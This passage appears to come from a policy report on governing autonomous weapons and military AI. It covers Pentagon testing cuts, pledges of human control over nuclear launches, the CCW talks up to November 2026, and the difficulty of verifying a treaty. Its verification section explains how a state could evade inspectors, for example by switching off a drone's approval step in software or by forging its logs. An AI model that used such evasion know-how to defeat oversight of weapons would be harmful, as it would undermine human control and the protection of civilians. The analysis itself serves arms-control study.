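All these safeguards need people with time to do the work and enough independence to report bad news, so staff cuts can weaken them even if the directive stays the same. Suppose a drone's developers release an update every week, and a test team needs three weeks to check one. Three teams can keep up. If the Pentagon cuts one team, the other two can check about 35 of the year's 52 updates, and the rest must wait or go into service untested.

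In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing to cut its staff by about half. He also cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists before the Minab strike.

A deadline for fielding weapons also gives officers a reason to prefer shorter tests, even if they act in good faith. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. A memo of 30 November calls for it to start work by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The office preparing the command can already influence testing priorities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

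Some of these measures are more independent than others. The officials who conduct the senior review work for the secretary of defense, and his deputy can waive the review. Military lawyers and testers also work within the department. A fail-safe review is supposed to be independent, but a government can choose sympathetic reviewers, withhold documents or decline to hold one. Judges are harder to remove, but they can rule only on the cases that reach them, usually long after the event.

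Limits built into a weapon need less supervision once it is in use. A drone with a 20-minute battery will come down after 20 minutes even if the testing office has closed and the officer who launched it isn't monitoring it, though it can still hit the wrong truck before then.

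## International pledges and treaty talks, 2014 to November 2026

A British rule that people must choose the targets does not apply to Russian drones, and a later British government can drop it. States have therefore also tried to restrain one another, by exchanging pledges about nuclear weapons and, since 2014, by discussing autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva.

### Pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons

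In June 2022 Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. Later that summer it made a wider commitment with France and the United States to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy review of October 2022 repeated this commitment for decisions by the president.

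China made a narrower pledge in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Peru that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia took part in neither joint statement.

Governments give up little by making these pledges, since none is known to be planning to let AI decide on a launch. The pledges can still be useful, because an official who opposes an automatic launch system can argue that it would break a public promise.

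But supporters of such a system could deny that it would, since neither joint statement requires the leader to decide after the warning arrives. Under Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, for example, the president would have made the decision himself, in peacetime.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia. A nuclear power that intended to keep people in charge might still object, because any debate about the whole command network touches on systems it keeps secret and could lead to calls for limits on software that removes false alarms. However, the resolution was not binding, and voting against it makes a government's own pledge of human control less reassuring.

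Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue could cover what their 2024 pledge leaves out.

### Warning, analysis and advice

A president could keep the promise Biden and Xi made, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if software produced nearly all the information he had when he chose. Suppose a warning program merges satellite and radar data and reports 40 incoming missiles. A language model summarises the intelligence but omits the only message that mentions a planned test. A planning program then ranks four responses, all of them strikes, and the president picks the second.

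The American, British and French commitment goes further because it covers actions that inform the decision. But it sets no minimum time for checking and does not require data from outside the program, so an officer who forwards the program's report after ten seconds still counts as "involved". The officers at Strategic Air Command would have counted as involved in June 1980 even without the direct sensor lines that exposed the error.

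The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. States could promise, for example, that officers will compare every warning with raw data from two kinds of sensor before it reaches a leader, or that every list of options will include waiting. Rivals could not verify these promises, but a country that launches after a false alarm will probably be destroyed in retaliation, so it has a strong reason to keep them anyway.

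### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States used a similar approach for other military AI. It announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states support the declaration, but Russia and China do not. The revision removed the first version's promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

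States that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of their systems, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to test the systems for the tasks they will perform. They also agree to train users to recognise automation bias and to build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. These measures correspond quite well to known failures, such as the Patriot crew's lack of practice with false alarms.

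The declaration does not ban any weapons, and nobody checks whether states follow it. When the United States, which wrote it, cut its testing office in 2025, other states could only complain under it. It is probably most useful as a checklist for armed forces that already want to be careful.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States add a protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and campaigners hope for a similar ban on autonomous weapons.

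Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement or insist on a weaker text. But the main military powers take part, so a rule they accept would cover the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.

The talks began in 2014. By the 2021 Review Conference, the states had agreed on a list of principles, including that people always remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the conference sent the matter back to a group of experts. The American delegation said then that it preferred a non-binding text that would help clarify what the law already required.

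In 2023 the members asked the experts to draw up elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Leaving that open let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations".

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The Red Cross would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

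Under this proposal, a drone that searches for human figures would be illegal everywhere, and a drone that keeps learning in the field probably would be too. An army could keep Harpy, which attacks radars, if it limited where and for how long the weapon searched. The drivers of the flour trucks would also depend on those limits for protection, because a truck is an object and the ban would cover only the targeting of people.

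The experts worked on a weaker version, the December 2025 draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026). Under it, states could not use autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and they were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring any that could not be used lawfully. They could keep the minimum number of these needed for training and developing countermeasures. Attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon, so the draft would mainly add the limit on making and owning certain weapons.

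The two versions differ most over a drone that hunts soldiers in an area without civilians. The Red Cross would ban it, while the draft would let an army use it if the drone spared wounded or surrendering soldiers. The stricter rule is easier to apply because nobody has to prove how well the software recognises surrender, but it would also forbid some attacks in which a drone would do less damage than artillery. Russia argues more broadly that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of a reliable weapon in a suitable place, but it is a reason to regulate these weapons carefully rather than leave them unregulated.

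### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts formally finished on 4 September 2026, though their last session ran until early the next morning. They had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. A week later, he presented the result to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that session.

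The agreed text is not binding. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgment and control to ensure attacks are lawful. It also lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

States took years to agree on the description, and in August the ICRC (2026) urged them not to weaken it. According to a second transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The description covers a weapon that chooses among targets when the people planning the attack have named only a class of them, but not one used against a specific group of targets the planners have picked out, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09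 makes much the same distinction, which may help explain why the United States could accept the description.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts to the final text, for which it blames Russia and the United States, among others. The experts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to the design and development of weapons, and to ethics. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

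Cutting traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and why, matters more than cutting "predictability". The requirement that people understand a weapon's expected effects covers part of what "predictability" would have covered, but nothing in the chair's summary replaces traceability. Without it, an inquiry into a mistaken strike may have to rely on the operator's memory.

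States also disagree about what the agreed words mean. Turkey said before the adoption that each "must" in the text reflected only existing obligations, and that human control did not have to be constant or direct. The American delegate praised the passages on judgment and control, but said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review a modified weapon. France listed some of the same gaps but still said it could support negotiations.

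### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members in favour in August, and by September there were 70, or 55 percent of the membership. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. That number is higher partly because some of those states do not belong to the CCW. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to less than joining a treaty would.

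Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Austria had argued that another round of discussion would not settle any issue the experts had left open. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

Russia said in September that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new preventive bans, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States wanted several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges about national practice and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that both countries favoured national guidelines over binding international rules. India did not want rules that would impede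 legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued for hours over a few words.

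Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told AFP for *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The experts now have two years to elaborate an international instrument and may also recommend whether it should be binding.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

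The experts are in a better position than after the 2021 conference, because they start with an agreed text and their task is to produce an instrument. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can block such rules again in 2028. Turkey has also stated for the record that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Unless several governments change their positions, a non-binding document seems the more likely result.

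### Whether to negotiate somewhere else

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a new process outside the current one. Campaigners had suggested this in 2021, citing the treaty on anti-personnel mines as a model. A group of governments negotiated that treaty in 1997 without waiting for the major powers, and most states have since joined it.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same pressure sooner, since armies in Ukraine already see self-guiding drones as a way to overcome jamming.

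South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks, saying that separate forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India made similar points. Their argument is good as long as the CCW has a realistic chance of producing rules. If the experts have produced none by 2028, a treaty among willing states would still be worth having. It could stop its members from selling such weapons and give their armed forces a common standard, though it would not bind the countries that now build the most advanced weapons.

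### A setting that an inspector cannot see

Any treaty would be hard to verify. Suppose it banned drones that choose their own targets. Two drones could have the same motors, cameras and computers, but one needs a pilot's approval before it attacks and the other has that step switched off. An inspector could examine both drones physically without finding a difference, and a technician could change either one after the inspector left. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because building a missile silo takes much longer than changing a drone's software.

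The experts' agreed description helps a little because it depends on what a weapon can do, so a state could not escape it by claiming that its drones normally wait for approval. But a software update can give an ordinary camera drone the same capability. Inspectors would have to count much of the world's supply of drones to cover every one that could receive the update, and if they counted only those that already had it, a state could install it on the day war began.

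Inspectors could ask to see the program and record its hash, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could then compare it with the hash of the program on drones chosen at random. If 5 percent of the drones carried a forbidden program, checking 60 would find at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60), but the result would be out of date after the next weekly update. Reading the program would not help much either, because nobody can tell from a network's weights everything it will attack.

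States also have a good reason to refuse to share a weapon's software, because an enemy who had a drone's program could test decoys against it until one worked. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

### Logs, physical limits and reports of incidents

A log could record who approved each attack and when. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, deleting an entry leaves a mismatch in those that follow. Such a log would help a country's own investigators, as the tapes from the Vincennes did. The log would show that an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, but not whether he looked at it properly.

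Logs are weaker evidence between rival states, because the state that owns a log could forge all of it or refuse to hand it over. A drone that explodes also destroys any log on board, and one without a radio link cannot send a copy home. Logs would therefore be most useful after an accident that both sides wanted to explain.

Physical limits are easier to check. The Red Cross has long proposed restricting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and some of these limits depend on parts an inspector can measure. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. With a five-minute battery, it can reach any point within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. A weapon whose only sensor is a radar receiver cannot search for people.

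A soldier can attach a larger battery, and some legitimate targets are far away. But limits on where a weapon may be used have another advantage. Violations often leave wreckage, so it is easier to catch a state using a forbidden weapon in a forbidden place than to prove that it owns one. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators could read the unencrypted target list in the drones they examined. Russia could encrypt the next version, but it would still have to explain a drone without an antenna in the middle of a city.

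States can also tell one another when something goes wrong. The American delegation in Geneva proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, to build confidence. A US-Chinese agreement announced in September 2026 included a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is closer than the Geneva proposal to what two navies would need in a crisis.

The idea dates back to at least 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that might create a risk of nuclear war. But having a channel does not guarantee a useful exchange, as Brezhnev found when he wrote to Carter about the false alarm of 1979.

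In the earlier example of two navies in a strait, a message would have come too late to save the first ship. But it might have stopped the southern navy from destroying the coastal radar in return, if the southern admiral believed that the northern missiles had launched automatically. He would have had some reason to doubt this, since a country that attacked on purpose might also blame its software. He would have been more likely to believe a navy that had reported harmless faults for years.
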